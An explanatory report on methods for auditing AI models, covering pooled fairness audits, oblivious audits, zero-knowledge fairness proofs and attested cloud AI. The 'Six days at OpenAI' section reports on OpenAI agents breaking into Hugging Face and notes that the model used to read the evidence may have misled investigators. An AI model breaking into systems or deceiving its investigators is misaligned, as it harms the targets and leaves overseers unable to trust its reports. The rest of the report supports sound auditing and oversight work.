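Several auditors can reduce the bias by pooling their results. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, simulated 20 auditors who each tested a language model on their own set of online comments. When the sets differed greatly, the middle 90% of the estimated gaps spanned 1.81 out of a possible 2, and many had the wrong sign. Adding up the auditors' counts fixes this, but averaging their gaps would not, because each auditor had a different mix of groups. Each auditor shares only four numbers, the total people and the favourable decisions in each of the two groups, so no one else sees its queries. A participant could still invent its counts. In one simulation, two dishonest auditors among 22 could make an unfair model pass, so the method gives less weight to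 auditors whose reports are inconsistent over time.

P2NIA has the provider supply the missing population. The auditor says how many records it wants and which groups it will compare. The provider runs its model on real records, then produces artificial records that preserve the important patterns. The auditor uses these to calculate the gap between the groups. The provider can create the artificial records by randomly changing entries in the real ones, as LinkedIn did with its survey answers. Or it can add noise to small tables, such as decisions by group, and generate records that fit those tables.

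In tests on two census datasets, this gave much better estimates than a black-box audit, but the comparison favored this method. The black-box auditor invented people by picking each attribute independently at random, which could produce unrealistic combinations, such as a teenage widow with a doctorate. Most of the published results also use a very weak privacy setting, ε = 10. Stricter settings made the estimates less accurate and, on one dataset, made some unstable.

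To measure a single approval gap, a provider could just publish noisy counts, which are accurate for large groups even at ε = 1. Artificial records are more useful when the auditor wants to calculate several measures from the same data, if the generator has preserved the patterns those measures depend on. In either case the auditor has to trust the provider, which could, for example, generate records that make its model look fair.

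### Hiding which answers the auditor checks

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, assume instead that the provider will cheat if it can. They cite a Reuters report that Meta monitored the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam ads in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up.

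Cheating takes little effort when a provider knows which cases the auditor will check. The minimum number of answers it must change is

changes = (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

With 200 people in each group and a gap 0.01 above the limit, changing two answers is enough.

Their remedy is an oblivious audit, in which the provider cannot tell which answers the auditor reads. From the auditor's side it works like this:

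1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases, which both can read.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a commitment, a cryptographic seal that fixes the answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor secretly picks a random sample. It includes some "canaries", cases for which it already knows the model's real answer, perhaps from using the public service as an ordinary customer.
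4. The auditor retrieves the answers it wants through private information retrieval, a method for reading an entry in a database without revealing which one.
5. It checks the answers against the seal, calculates the approval gap and looks for canaries with the wrong answer.

To retrieve an answer, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else. Suppose the provider's answers are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the third, so the auditor's list is 0, 0, 1, 0. The provider multiplies each answer by the matching entry and adds the products, which gives 1, the third answer. The list and the total stay encrypted, so the provider can't read them, and it performs the same steps whichever answer the auditor wants.

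Godinot and colleagues calculated how often canaries would expose a provider trying to hide half of its approval gap. The candidate sets were twice as large as the audit samples, and each audit had 50 canaries.

| Dataset and groups | Changes needed, ordinary audit | Changes needed, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
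| Criminal reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The method roughly doubled the chance of detection in the harder cases, but that chance remained negligible for hate speech, where the smaller group made up 8% of the data and the gap was tiny.

The improvement also depends on how cautious the provider is. The figures are for a provider that wants to be at least 80% sure of passing. It can't know which sample the auditor will draw, so it needs a safety margin, and the calculation uses one so cautious that the provider has to erase the entire gap. In the reoffending data, a provider that accepts roughly even odds of passing could make about 78 changes. That is 2.8% of the candidate answers, the same share as in the ordinary audit, so the canaries would catch it no more often.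 But the provider would no longer be certain of passing, as it is when it knows the sample.

With a database big enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, each retrieval took only about a millisecond and 8 kilobytes of traffic, not counting preparation. The provider also has to run its model on cases that the auditor never checks.

An oblivious audit hides the auditor's choices but does not hide the people in the candidate set. If those people are the provider's customers, the auditor can read their records, so a public or artificial dataset would be safer. An oblivious audit also cannot show that the answers came from the model customers use, a problem that zero-knowledge proofs address. An auditor who can pass as an ordinary customer throughout the audit, like the researchers who bought paired ads on Meta, does not need to hide individual queries.

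### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had restricted access. Goyal and colleagues cite the investigation as evidence that outsiders have little authority even after a serious incident. They add that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's AI safety law, which defines reportable incidents narrowly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of access in detail. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, supplied two of the three investigators.

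They had plenty of data and computing capacity. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The original plan was two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. To test whether the records were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

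The investigators had much less access to the systems themselves. They could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not retrieve it directly. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so even its own researchers could not use it. The investigators could reconstruct what the agents had done, but they could not rerun that model to see how it would behave in other circumstances. The agreed questions did not cover that, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

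The amount of material also weakened the investigation, because the investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, even though agents running that model had taken part in the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled the investigators.

OpenAI also limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. The usual stated reason for redactions is intellectual property, not anyone's privacy. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

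## Zero-knowledge proofs: certifying the fairness of a secret model

Zero-knowledge proofs, unlike an oblivious audit, can show that the answers an auditor checks came from the model customers use. A lender can use them to prove to a regulator that its model meets a fairness threshold, and then to each applicant that the same model decided her case, without revealing the model to either of them.

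The second proof matters because a provider may run one model during an audit and another afterwards. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) mentions a study in which Meta and independent scientists examined how Facebook's recommendation algorithm affects polarisation. Critics later found that the algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it.

### Sealing the model

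The lender first commits to its model. It adds a long random number to the file of the model's parameters and runs both through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The lender publishes this string, called the commitment, and keeps the file and the random number secret.

A good commitment is hiding, meaning that the string reveals nothing about the model. This requires the random number, because without it a rival who had guessed the parameters could check the guess by hashing it and comparing the strings. A good commitment is also binding, meaning that the lender cannot find a second model that matches the same string. To open the commitment, the lender would hand over the model file and the random number, and anyone could recompute the string. In a fairness audit, the lender never opens the commitment and instead proves facts about the committed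 model.

### Proving something without revealing it

A small example shows how such a proof is possible. The lender has a secret number, 6. It raises 5 to the power of 6, divides the result by 23 and publishes the remainder, 8. Real systems, like LinkedIn's matching of members, use numbers too large for anyone to work out the secret from the remainder. The lender now wants to prove that it knows the secret.

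1. The lender picks a random number, say 3, raises 5 to that power and sends the regulator the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 10.
2. The regulator tosses a coin. On heads it asks for the random number, and on tails it asks for the random number plus the secret.
3. On heads the lender sends 3, and the regulator checks that 5³ leaves a remainder of 10. On tails the lender sends 9, and the regulator checks that 5⁹ leaves the same remainder as 10 × 8. Both leave 11.

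Every zero-knowledge proof needs three properties, and this one has them all:

- **Completeness** means that an honest prover can convince the other side. A lender that knows the secret passes every round.
- **Soundness** means that a dishonest prover almost certainly cannot. A lender that doesn't know the secret can prepare for heads or for tails, but not for both, because anyone with both answers could subtract one from the other and get the secret. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million.
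- **Zero knowledge** means that the other side learns only that the statement is true. The regulator sees either the random number or the sum, never both from the same round. The lender also counts in a circle, returning to 0 after 21, so a sum of 9 is equally likely whatever the secret is.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira et al., 2025) explains how the idea extends to a whole model. Software rewrites the model's calculation as a list of additions and multiplications, and the lender proves that it knows secret values that make every line correct. Neural networks also contain steps that don't fit this form, such as replacing every negative number with zero. For these, the lender proves that each input and its output appear together in a public table of correct pairs.

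Many systems also replace the coin tosses with the output of a hash function, which the lender cannot control. The lender can then produce the proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

### One lender, one regulator and many applicants

Suppose a regulator requires that approval rates for men and women differ by no more than 5 percentage points, which is a limit on the demographic parity gap. The audit could go as follows:

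1. The lender sends the regulator a commitment to its model.
2. The regulator sends the lender a set of test applications, each marked with the applicant's sex.
3. The lender runs the sealed model on them and counts the men, the women and the approvals in each group. It proves that the counts are right and that the gap between the two approval rates is at most 0.05.
4. The regulator signs the commitment and publishes it.
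5. When a customer applies for a loan, the lender sends her its decision and a proof that the sealed model reaches that decision from her details. She checks the proof against the published commitment.

The regulator never learns the individual decisions, or even the exact gap. If the lender switches to another model after step 4, it cannot produce valid proofs for step 5 whenever the two models disagree.

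The applicant learns that the certified model decided her case, but not why it refused her. In the Austrian dispute over a phone contract, a proof like this could have confirmed that Dun & Bradstreet had applied its usual formula to CK's data, but it would not have given her the explanation she wanted.

Proofs also often take orders of magnitude more computation than the calculations they cover, so researchers have looked for statements about fairness that take less computation to prove than step 3, or for ways to avoid a separate proof for every customer. The resulting systems prove quite different things.

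### FairProof: similar applicants get the same decision

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies individual fairness, the idea that a model should treat similar people similarly. With each decision, a loan applicant gets a radius and a proof that the lender calculated it correctly. Anyone whose record lies within that distance of hers would get the same decision. The distance ignores sensitive attributes such as sex, so a man and a woman with identical finances are at distance zero.

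For example, a lender approves anyone for whom 3 × income + 4 × savings is at least 100, counting in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 20 and savings of 15 scores 120. The shortest distance from her record to the line between approval and refusal is

(120 − 100) / √(3² + 4²) = 4

so her radius is 4. Now suppose the lender deducts 10 points from every woman's score. She scores 110, and her distance from the line falls to 2. A man with the same finances is still at 4, but the certificate has to cover both sexes, so the radius is 2. If the deduction were 30 points, the lender would refuse her and approve him, and the radius would be zero.

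The radius also measures robustness, because a typing error or a small manipulation of her finances cannot flip the decision if it moves her record by less than that distance. An ordinary robustness test tries some altered inputs and may miss one that changes the output. Certified robustness is a proof that no alteration up to a given size would change it. Yadav and colleagues use this link between fairness and robustness to calculate their fairness certificates.

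A single certificate is hard to interpret, however. An applicant who scores 101 has a radius of only 0.2 even if the model ignores sex completely, because she is close to the cutoff. A model that refuses everyone would get perfect certificates. The radius also depends on how someone chooses to measure distance. If that measure treats two postcodes as far apart, a model can discriminate by postcode without reducing the radius, and postcodes can reveal race. A regulator can therefore learn little from the certificates about the gap between groups, but could compare the typical radius under different models.

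The main practical limit is the size of the model. The tests used neural networks with at most about 130 parameters, and a proof took up to about four minutes to produce and three seconds to check. A neural network's boundary between approval and refusal consists of many flat pieces, and the proof has to account for those near the applicant. *Certified but Private* (2026) presents a newer method for proving properties such as robustness for larger secret networks.

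### FairZK: a limit calculated from the parameters

In *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the lender calculates an upper limit on the gap without running the model on anyone's data. It uses the model's parameters and a few statistics about the two groups, which might come from a census. The lender then proves that it did this calculation correctly.

For logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, the limit is

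gap ≤ ¼ × | Σ wᵢdᵢ | + ½ × Σ |wᵢ|mᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of feature i, dᵢ is the difference between the two groups' averages for that feature, and mᵢ is the furthest that anyone lies from their own group's average. The first term covers the difference between the average members of the two groups, and the second allows for people who differ from their group's average.

Suppose a model gives income a weight of 0.4 and savings a weight of 0.2. On a standard scale, the groups' averages differ by 0.5 for income and 0.3 for savings, and nobody is more than 3 units from their group's average on either. The first term is ¼ × (0.20 + 0.06) = 0.065. The second is ½ × (1.2 + 0.6) = 0.9. The limit on the gap is therefore 0.965, which is almost useless because a gap can never exceed 1. The second term would stay at 0.9 even if the groups had identical averages.

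For a neural network, the calculation goes layer by layer, using the most that each layer could magnify a difference between two inputs, and these maximums build up across the layers. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks to predict people's incomes, with real gaps between men and women of 0.138, 0.095 and 0.007. FairZK gave them scores of 98, 57 and 55. All three scores are far above 1, the largest possible gap, so none rules out any gap. The last two scores are also close together, although one real gap was about 14 times the other.

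Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are loose. They suggest using the scores to compare models with the same structure, perhaps with public models as reference points. A regulator could not use the scores to enforce a limit of 5 points.

Another problem is that the formula covers the gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities, which can differ from the gap in approvals. If everyone in one group gets 0.51 and everyone in the other gets 0.49, the averages differ by only 0.02, but a lender that approves people above 0.5 approves all of one group and none of the other.

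In return, FairZK is fast and needs no individual's records. For a network with 47 million parameters, one core of a laptop processor produced the proof in 343 seconds and checked it in about 16 seconds. Much of the speed comes from proving that an answer is right instead of proving each step of finding it. The lender calculates beforehand how much each layer magnifies differences, and the proof only confirms the result. Whoever checks the proof learns the model's structure, such as the number and size of its layers, unless the lender pads the model with dummy parts.

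### OATH: checking a sample of real decisions

In *OATH*, Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) measure the gap among a provider's actual customers without making them wait for a proof with each decision. They estimate that even a highly optimised proof system that ignores fairness would need around nine minutes per answer for a fairly large image-recognition network.

OATH has three phases:

1. **Certification.** The lender commits to a model and a dataset of its own choice, and proves that the approval gap on that dataset is below the limit.
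2. **Live decisions.** A customer sends a signed application, and the lender returns a signed decision. The customer's software then sends the auditor a commitment to both, which the auditor cannot read. If the records later disagree, the signatures show who changed them. They protect the lender too, because a customer who was angry about a refusal might want to make it look like a cheat.
3. **Audit.** The lender commits to its records of all the applications and decisions, and proves that the approval gap across them is within the limit. The auditor then picks a random sample from each group. For every case in the sample, the lender proves that the sealed model made the decision and that the record matches the customer's commitment.

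The audit relies on the arithmetic of sampling. If 1% of the lender's answers are wrong, a randomly chosen answer is right with a probability of 0.99. The probability that a check of 300 answers finds at least one wrong one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This result hardly depends on whether the lender has made ten thousand decisions or ten million, but it depends heavily on how rare wrong answers are. If only 0.1% of answers are wrong, the auditor has about a 26% chance of finding one with 300 checks, and needs about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

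Franzese and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about the gap. A lender that wants to hide two points of its gap could falsify 1% of the records in each group, lowering one approval rate and raising the other. In general, if the lender changes the measured gap by c and the auditor checks n answers per group,

probability of detection ≥ 1 − (1 − c/2)ⁿ

With c = 0.02 and n = 300, this gives the same 95%. In their tests they checked 7,600 answers, 3,800 per group. A lender that hid one percentage point would go undetected about five times in a billion, and one that hid a quarter of a point would go undetected less than 1% of the time.

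This detection rate is much higher than that of the canaries in an oblivious audit, because the auditor doesn't need to know any right answers in advance. The proof shows whether an answer is right, so the auditor can check thousands of cases without seeing the applications.

On a laptop, with a logistic regression model, the extra steps took about 0.23 seconds per customer, and each audit took about 83 minutes. Most of that time went into checking that the records matched the customers' commitments. Larger models take far longer. Zhang and colleagues point out that OATH's estimate for a network with 42.5 million parameters is 115 days.

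OATH also requires customers' software to send the commitments and their applications to state which group they belong to, which many lenders never ask. The auditor learns how many applicants belong to each group, but nothing about any individual. The guarantee assumes that the lender, the auditor and the customers don't collude, and that nobody invents customers. A lender that could add thousands of fake applicants could make its approval gap whatever it liked.

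*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the system, emphasises that such a certificate covers the data a provider receives in use, not a fixed test set. The certificate can therefore show that a model has become less fair as the customers change, but only after the model has made the decisions.

### AudiFair: test data that neither side controls

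*AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni et al., 2026) is designed to certify a model before it decides anyone's case, and without involving customers. The regulator therefore needs test data that the lender cannot tailor to its model. The lender also needs protection from a hostile regulator, who could pick cases that make the model look bad.

AudiFair addresses this by combining commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with coin tossing, a way for two parties who distrust each other to generate random numbers together. In a simple version, the lender picks a digit, say 7, and sends the regulator a commitment to it. The regulator replies with its own digit, say 5. The lender then opens its commitment. They add the two digits to get 12 and keep the last digit, 2. The lender had to fix its digit before seeing the regulator's, and the regulator had to choose without knowing the lender's, so neither could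 control the result. If the lender refuses to open its commitment, it fails the audit.

The two sides use the jointly generated randomness to produce test data in a way that both can check. In one test, the data had 10,000 cases with 10 features each. The model was built with XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the results of many small decision trees. It had 100 trees, each with at most three questions per applicant. The lender's side took 42 seconds to produce the proof, and the regulator's side took 2 seconds to check it.

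These times would be practical for a real audit, and banks use models of this kind. But the certified gap can be misleading if the lender's applicants differ from the test data, as in the audits that tested a Californian model on people from other states.

### How far the proofs scale

| System | What the lender proves | Model in the test | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Everyone within a stated distance of this applicant gets the same decision | Neural network, 130 parameters | Up to about 4 minutes per applicant | Up to about 3 seconds |
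| FairZK | The gap in average predictions is below a calculated limit | Neural network, 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | About 16 seconds |
| OATH | The gap among real customers is within the limit, subject to sampling | Logistic regression | About 5,000 seconds per audit | Included, because both sides take part |
| AudiFair | The model is fair on test data that neither side controlled | 100 decision trees | 42 seconds | 2 seconds |

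The times were measured on different computers and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. FairZK handles by far the largest model in the table partly because it proves the weakest statement.

*ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for US bank supervisors, comes closest to the lender in the example. It applies proofs to 32,768 real mortgage applications from 2022, split into 32 batches, and uses a random number to select the cases so that the bank cannot pick favourable ones. Each batch took less than 4 seconds to prove. The combined approval gap was within 0.0029 of the true value in the data set aside for testing, which is about the error that random sampling alone would cause. The paper also describes how proofs could cover other supervisory requirements, such as robustness, but its experiments tested only the gap.

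Proofs for small lending models are therefore practical today, but proofs for chatbots take much longer. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that needs 15 minutes on graphics processors to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, so proving thousands of test answers would take weeks on the same equipment. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the computation required still depends heavily on the network's design and the length of the text it processes. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving how a provider trained a model is even harder, because training repeats an enormous number of steps.

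Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that proofs are feasible for a range of models, especially where the work can run in the background. Taking an hour to generate a proof is acceptable for a yearly fairness audit but too slow for a customer waiting at a checkout.

### When a valid proof does not hold for new customers

A valid proof can mislead when the audit data is known in advance, because the certified result may not hold for new data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) certified a model as over 99% accurate when it was less than 30% accurate on fresh samples of the same kind.

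The cryptography worked as intended. Soundness guarantees only the exact statement that the provider proves, and here that statement covered one list of cases, while customers and regulators care about future cases. The commitment did not help either, because it only ensures that the provider keeps using the model that passed.

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly open to this problem, often because the designers expected auditors to use public datasets. FairProof and OATH avoid it because they examine decisions about real customers. Some of the researchers who raised the problem also designed OATH or AudiFair, so they have an interest in the alternatives, but the weakness they describe doesn't depend on which system one prefers.

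Their remedy is to fix the order of events:

1. The provider commits to its finished model.
2. Only then does the auditor draw a fresh set of test cases at random from the relevant population, independently of the model and its training data.
3. The provider proves that the sealed model meets the requirement on those cases.

In the earlier example, the regulator therefore has to keep its test applications secret until it receives the lender's commitment. The lender then cannot fit the model to the test, so the test cases can be treated as an ordinary random sample. The regulator can use standard statistics to calculate how far the result may differ from the model's performance in the whole population.

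For accuracy, Luck and colleagues give the rule in full. Let t be the highest error rate that the regulator will accept, and δ a safety margin. The model passes if its error rate on n test cases is at most t + δ. The probability that a model with a true error rate of t fails by bad luck, or that one with a true error rate above t + 2δ passes by good luck, is in each case at most

2 × e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 0.02, this probability is less than one in a thousand. If the regulator accepts an error rate of 5%, the pass mark is 7%, and a model that is wrong more than 9% of the time will almost certainly fail. Halving the margin to 0.01 takes four times as many cases, or 40,000.

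Measuring an approval gap takes more data, because the auditor has to estimate a rate for each group. If a minority makes up 5% of applicants, a random sample has to include about 200,000 people to contain 10,000 from that minority. The auditor could instead sample each group separately, but only if it knows in advance which group each person belongs to.

### A constant need for fresh data

The auditor can use each test set only once, because the lender has to run its model on the cases to produce the proof and so sees them all. When the lender updates the model, it needs a new commitment, and the auditor needs new cases. At 10,000 cases per audit, monthly updates would use up 120,000 cases a year.

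Somebody has to supply the test cases, along with each applicant's group or repayment record, and realistic cases describe real people. In this arrangement, the zero-knowledge proof protects the lender's model but does not protect the people in the test set. If the regulator collects records from other banks, the lender regularly sees the finances of people who never applied to it, even though the method was supposed to reduce the exposure of personal data.

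Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives to collecting new data for each audit. The auditor could hide the test cases from the lender with secure computation, similar to LinkedIn's method for comparing two teams' records. It could then reuse them, but the extra encryption would make the already slow proofs slower. Or it could audit customers' real applications continuously, as OATH does. That exposes no application to anyone new, but it requires the customers' cooperation and a record of each customer's group.

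Artificial test cases avoid exposing real applicants directly, but someone still has to learn their patterns from real records and update them as the population changes. FairZK needs only a few group averages and ranges, which a statistics office could publish with noise added, but the limits it proves are too loose to show whether a lender's approval rates differ by 5 percentage points.

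## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: hardware that proves which software it runs

Zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow for most chatbots. Special hardware can provide similar evidence with little delay, but users have to trust the company that made it. Apple has relied on such hardware since 2024 to support a claim about data governance. When a request is too demanding for the AI model on an iPhone, iPad or Mac, the device sends it to servers called Private Cloud Compute (PCC). According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers use the request only to answer it and delete it afterwards, and nobody at Apple can read it, including the staff who run the servers.

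Encryption alone cannot deliver this, because the model must process readable text. LinkedIn's fairness test could add up encrypted numbers, but a modern AI model requires vastly more computation. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review of Google's rival system, concludes that any practical AI service must process readable data for the foreseeable future.

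### Why an audit report is not enough

Apple also commissions conventional audits of PCC, published as SOC 3 reports. Each report covers 12 months, and a new one comes out every quarter. According to Apple, the audits examine how it prepares, checks and protects the servers, but the auditor offers no assurance about the AI services themselves.

Even with a broader audit, a user would not know what will happen to the request she is about to send, because auditors check procedures and samples over a period. Apple gives examples of how an ordinary cloud service can break its promises by accident. A new version may log user data that the old one ignored, or an administrator may copy private data while trying to rescue a failing server. Outsiders would have no way to notice. Publishing the software would not help much, because a phone normally cannot check whether a server is running the published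 version.

### How a phone checks a server

PCC is a trusted execution environment, like the one that hid the evaluators' questions in the Gemini pilot. The processor in such an environment typically encrypts the protected memory with keys that the rest of the machine never receives. Most cloud companies protect a "confidential virtual machine", a simulated computer running inside a larger server, but Apple's original design protects the whole server. The server uses Apple's own chips and a stripped-down operating system with no remote login tools, and only approved types of operating data can leave it.

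The user also needs to know which software is inside. This starts with a measured start-up, in which the machine hashes each program before running it. Many systems combine the hashes into one running value:

new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash(next program))

Changing any program, or the order in which programs start, changes the final measurement. A malicious program cannot erase its own trace, because the machine measures each program before running it.

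In remote attestation, a security chip signs the measurement with a secret key that never leaves the chip, and a certificate shows that the chip is genuine. The signed statement also has to cover the server's public encryption key. Otherwise one server could supply a valid attestation while another received the data.

For PCC, the process works like this:

1. Apple adds the measurements of each software release to a public log.
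2. A server starts up. It runs only code that Apple has signed, and a security processor guards the key for decrypting requests.
3. The user's device gets the attestations of a small group of servers. It checks their certificates and looks for their measurements in the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. If a server's software is not in the log, the device sends it nothing.
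5. The server answers and deletes the request. It also picks a new random key for its storage at every restart, which makes anything left there unreadable.

The log is append-only, so nobody can remove an entry without detection. If Apple built a version of the software that secretly copied one person's requests, her phone would not send data to it unless Apple listed it in the log, and that entry would remain as evidence.

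However, the log contains only measurements. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days, or sooner if it releases a relevant update. A release that broke Apple's privacy claims could therefore handle requests for up to 90 days before outsiders could examine it. The log makes cheating risky for Apple but does not prevent it. Users also have to trust Apple's software on their phones to carry out the checks.

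PCC also makes it hard to target a particular person. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and single-use credentials show that a request is legitimate without identifying the sender. If requests were spread evenly, an attacker who took over one server in 1,000 would see roughly one request in 1,000 and could not choose whose requests to see.

### What outside researchers can inspect

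Apple publishes the software for every PCC release in the form the servers run, along with source code for some of the parts most important to security. Researchers can run PCC software on a Mac in what Apple calls a Virtual Research Environment, and Apple pays them for finding serious flaws. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early assessment by a security firm, called the design "exceptional" and said it went beyond most other cloud AI services.

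*Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry, reports a serious flaw that the company's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, found using the research environment. The flaw let an attacker write files with the highest privileges while a server was starting. Selmanaj used it to redirect operating data about the server's AI work to his own machine, and received $150,000 for the discovery. Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026) describes this data as linked to users' AI requests. Such data does not necessarily include the text of a request, but it was supposed to stay under Apple's control.

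The discovery counts in favour of Apple's openness, since an outsider found the flaw using Apple's tools and published code. It also shows that a matching measurement is not enough, because a phone can confirm that a server runs the published software, but that software may still have flaws.

In June 2026, Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres because some new features need more powerful models. These servers use NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), Intel processors and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple still controls the software and that a public ledger lists all the hardware. Where a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so corrupting one should not be enough to expose that data. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer, so the earliest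 preview users did not have all of them.

### Google's and Meta's versions

Google makes a similar promise to its phone users about Private AI Compute, but Google's own systems check the attestations. The phone has a public key built into its software. A server can use the matching private key to decrypt the phone's request only after Google's central control system, Borg Prime, has checked that the server is running approved software.

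Google hired the security firm NCC Group, which spent 100 person-days reviewing the system. Anderson and colleagues concluded that it protects users well against a rogue employee, but that user data could still be exposed if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so", for example by having Borg Prime approve altered software. They consider some such power unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that process the data. The review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based platform that protects some of the servers.

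At the launch in November 2025, Google published only hashes of the server software. It called the outside review a "foundational step" and promised to let outsiders verify more later, including the attestations.

Meta's Private Processing is closer to Apple's design. It gives WhatsApp users AI summaries of messages that Meta cannot read. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the app checks the server's measurements against a third-party log before sending anything. Cloudflare keeps the log, and Fastly runs the relay that hides users' IP addresses.

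| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the server's software | The user's device, against a public log | Google's internal systems | The WhatsApp app, against a log kept by Cloudflare |
| What outsiders can inspect | The software for every release, some source code and research tools | Hashes of the software at launch, with more planned | Meta promised the server software and some source code |
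| Who could still break the promise | Apple, which controls the software on both the servers and the phones | Google as an organisation | Meta, by hiding malicious behaviour in closed code or colluding with Cloudflare or Fastly |

Two reviews found errors in Meta's system before its launch. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), another NCC Group report, lists 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them serious. Meta fully resolved 16, partly addressed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed, explaining why.

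Several of the errors would have made a valid attestation misleading:

- The server loaded some settings after the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used them to add malicious code without changing the measurement.
- The attestation did not include anything new from each connection. An attacker who broke into one server once could have reused its attestation indefinitely to impersonate a genuine server. Meta now includes a random number from the user's device each time.
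- The server's processor could misreport which security updates it had installed. An attacker could have exploited an old flaw while appearing to run the latest version.

Meta fixed all three. Trail of Bits concluded that the basic idea is sound, but that other companies are likely to repeat these mistakes. The reviews were more useful than a statement that Meta used secure hardware, because in each case the hardware worked as designed and users could still have lost their privacy.

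Outsiders still can't check everything. Bakos Lang and colleagues say that full verification would require Meta to publish the source code of every component and let others rebuild identical software from it. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress toward this but had not fully achieved it.

### Tying a test score to a model

The same hardware can also support claims about how well a model performs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that runs a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) inside a trusted execution environment. The system hides the questions from the provider and the model's weights from the auditor. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that got the published score.

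The process has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the protected environment, the provider can have the environment make a compressed version. A signed statement links the hashes of the original and the compressed model.
2. **Audit.** The provider and the auditor each check the environment's attestation, then encrypt their material so that only the environment can read it. It runs the auditor's code on the model and releases a single overall score. A signed statement in a public log links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score.
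3. **Use.** The provider loads the model into another protected environment, which refuses to continue if the model's hash does not match the log. Each user gets an answer with a signed statement linking it to the model and its score.

The second and third stages do what the lender's zero-knowledge proofs did for its regulator and customers. But here the test cases stay hidden from the provider, so the auditor can reuse them. The auditor can't reuse them indefinitely, because a provider that tested many versions of its model and kept the highest scorer would gradually fit the model to the hidden test.

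Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using Amazon's protected environments. These did not support GPUs, so the model ran on a CPU, and the team compressed it to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising, and toxic replies.

| | Protected environment | Same number of processor cores, no protection | GPU, no protection |
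|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Compressed | Compressed | Uncompressed |
| Tokens (words or word pieces) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these rates, a million-token test would take more than six days and cost $58 in the protected environment, compared with about 83 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU. The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of the GPU, but that figure is for the unprotected processor. At the paper's prices, the protected version costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

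Most of this cost came from running without a GPU. The protection itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it required a larger machine. The protection made no clear difference to the scores, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small gaps between the two compressed versions to randomness in the model's answers.

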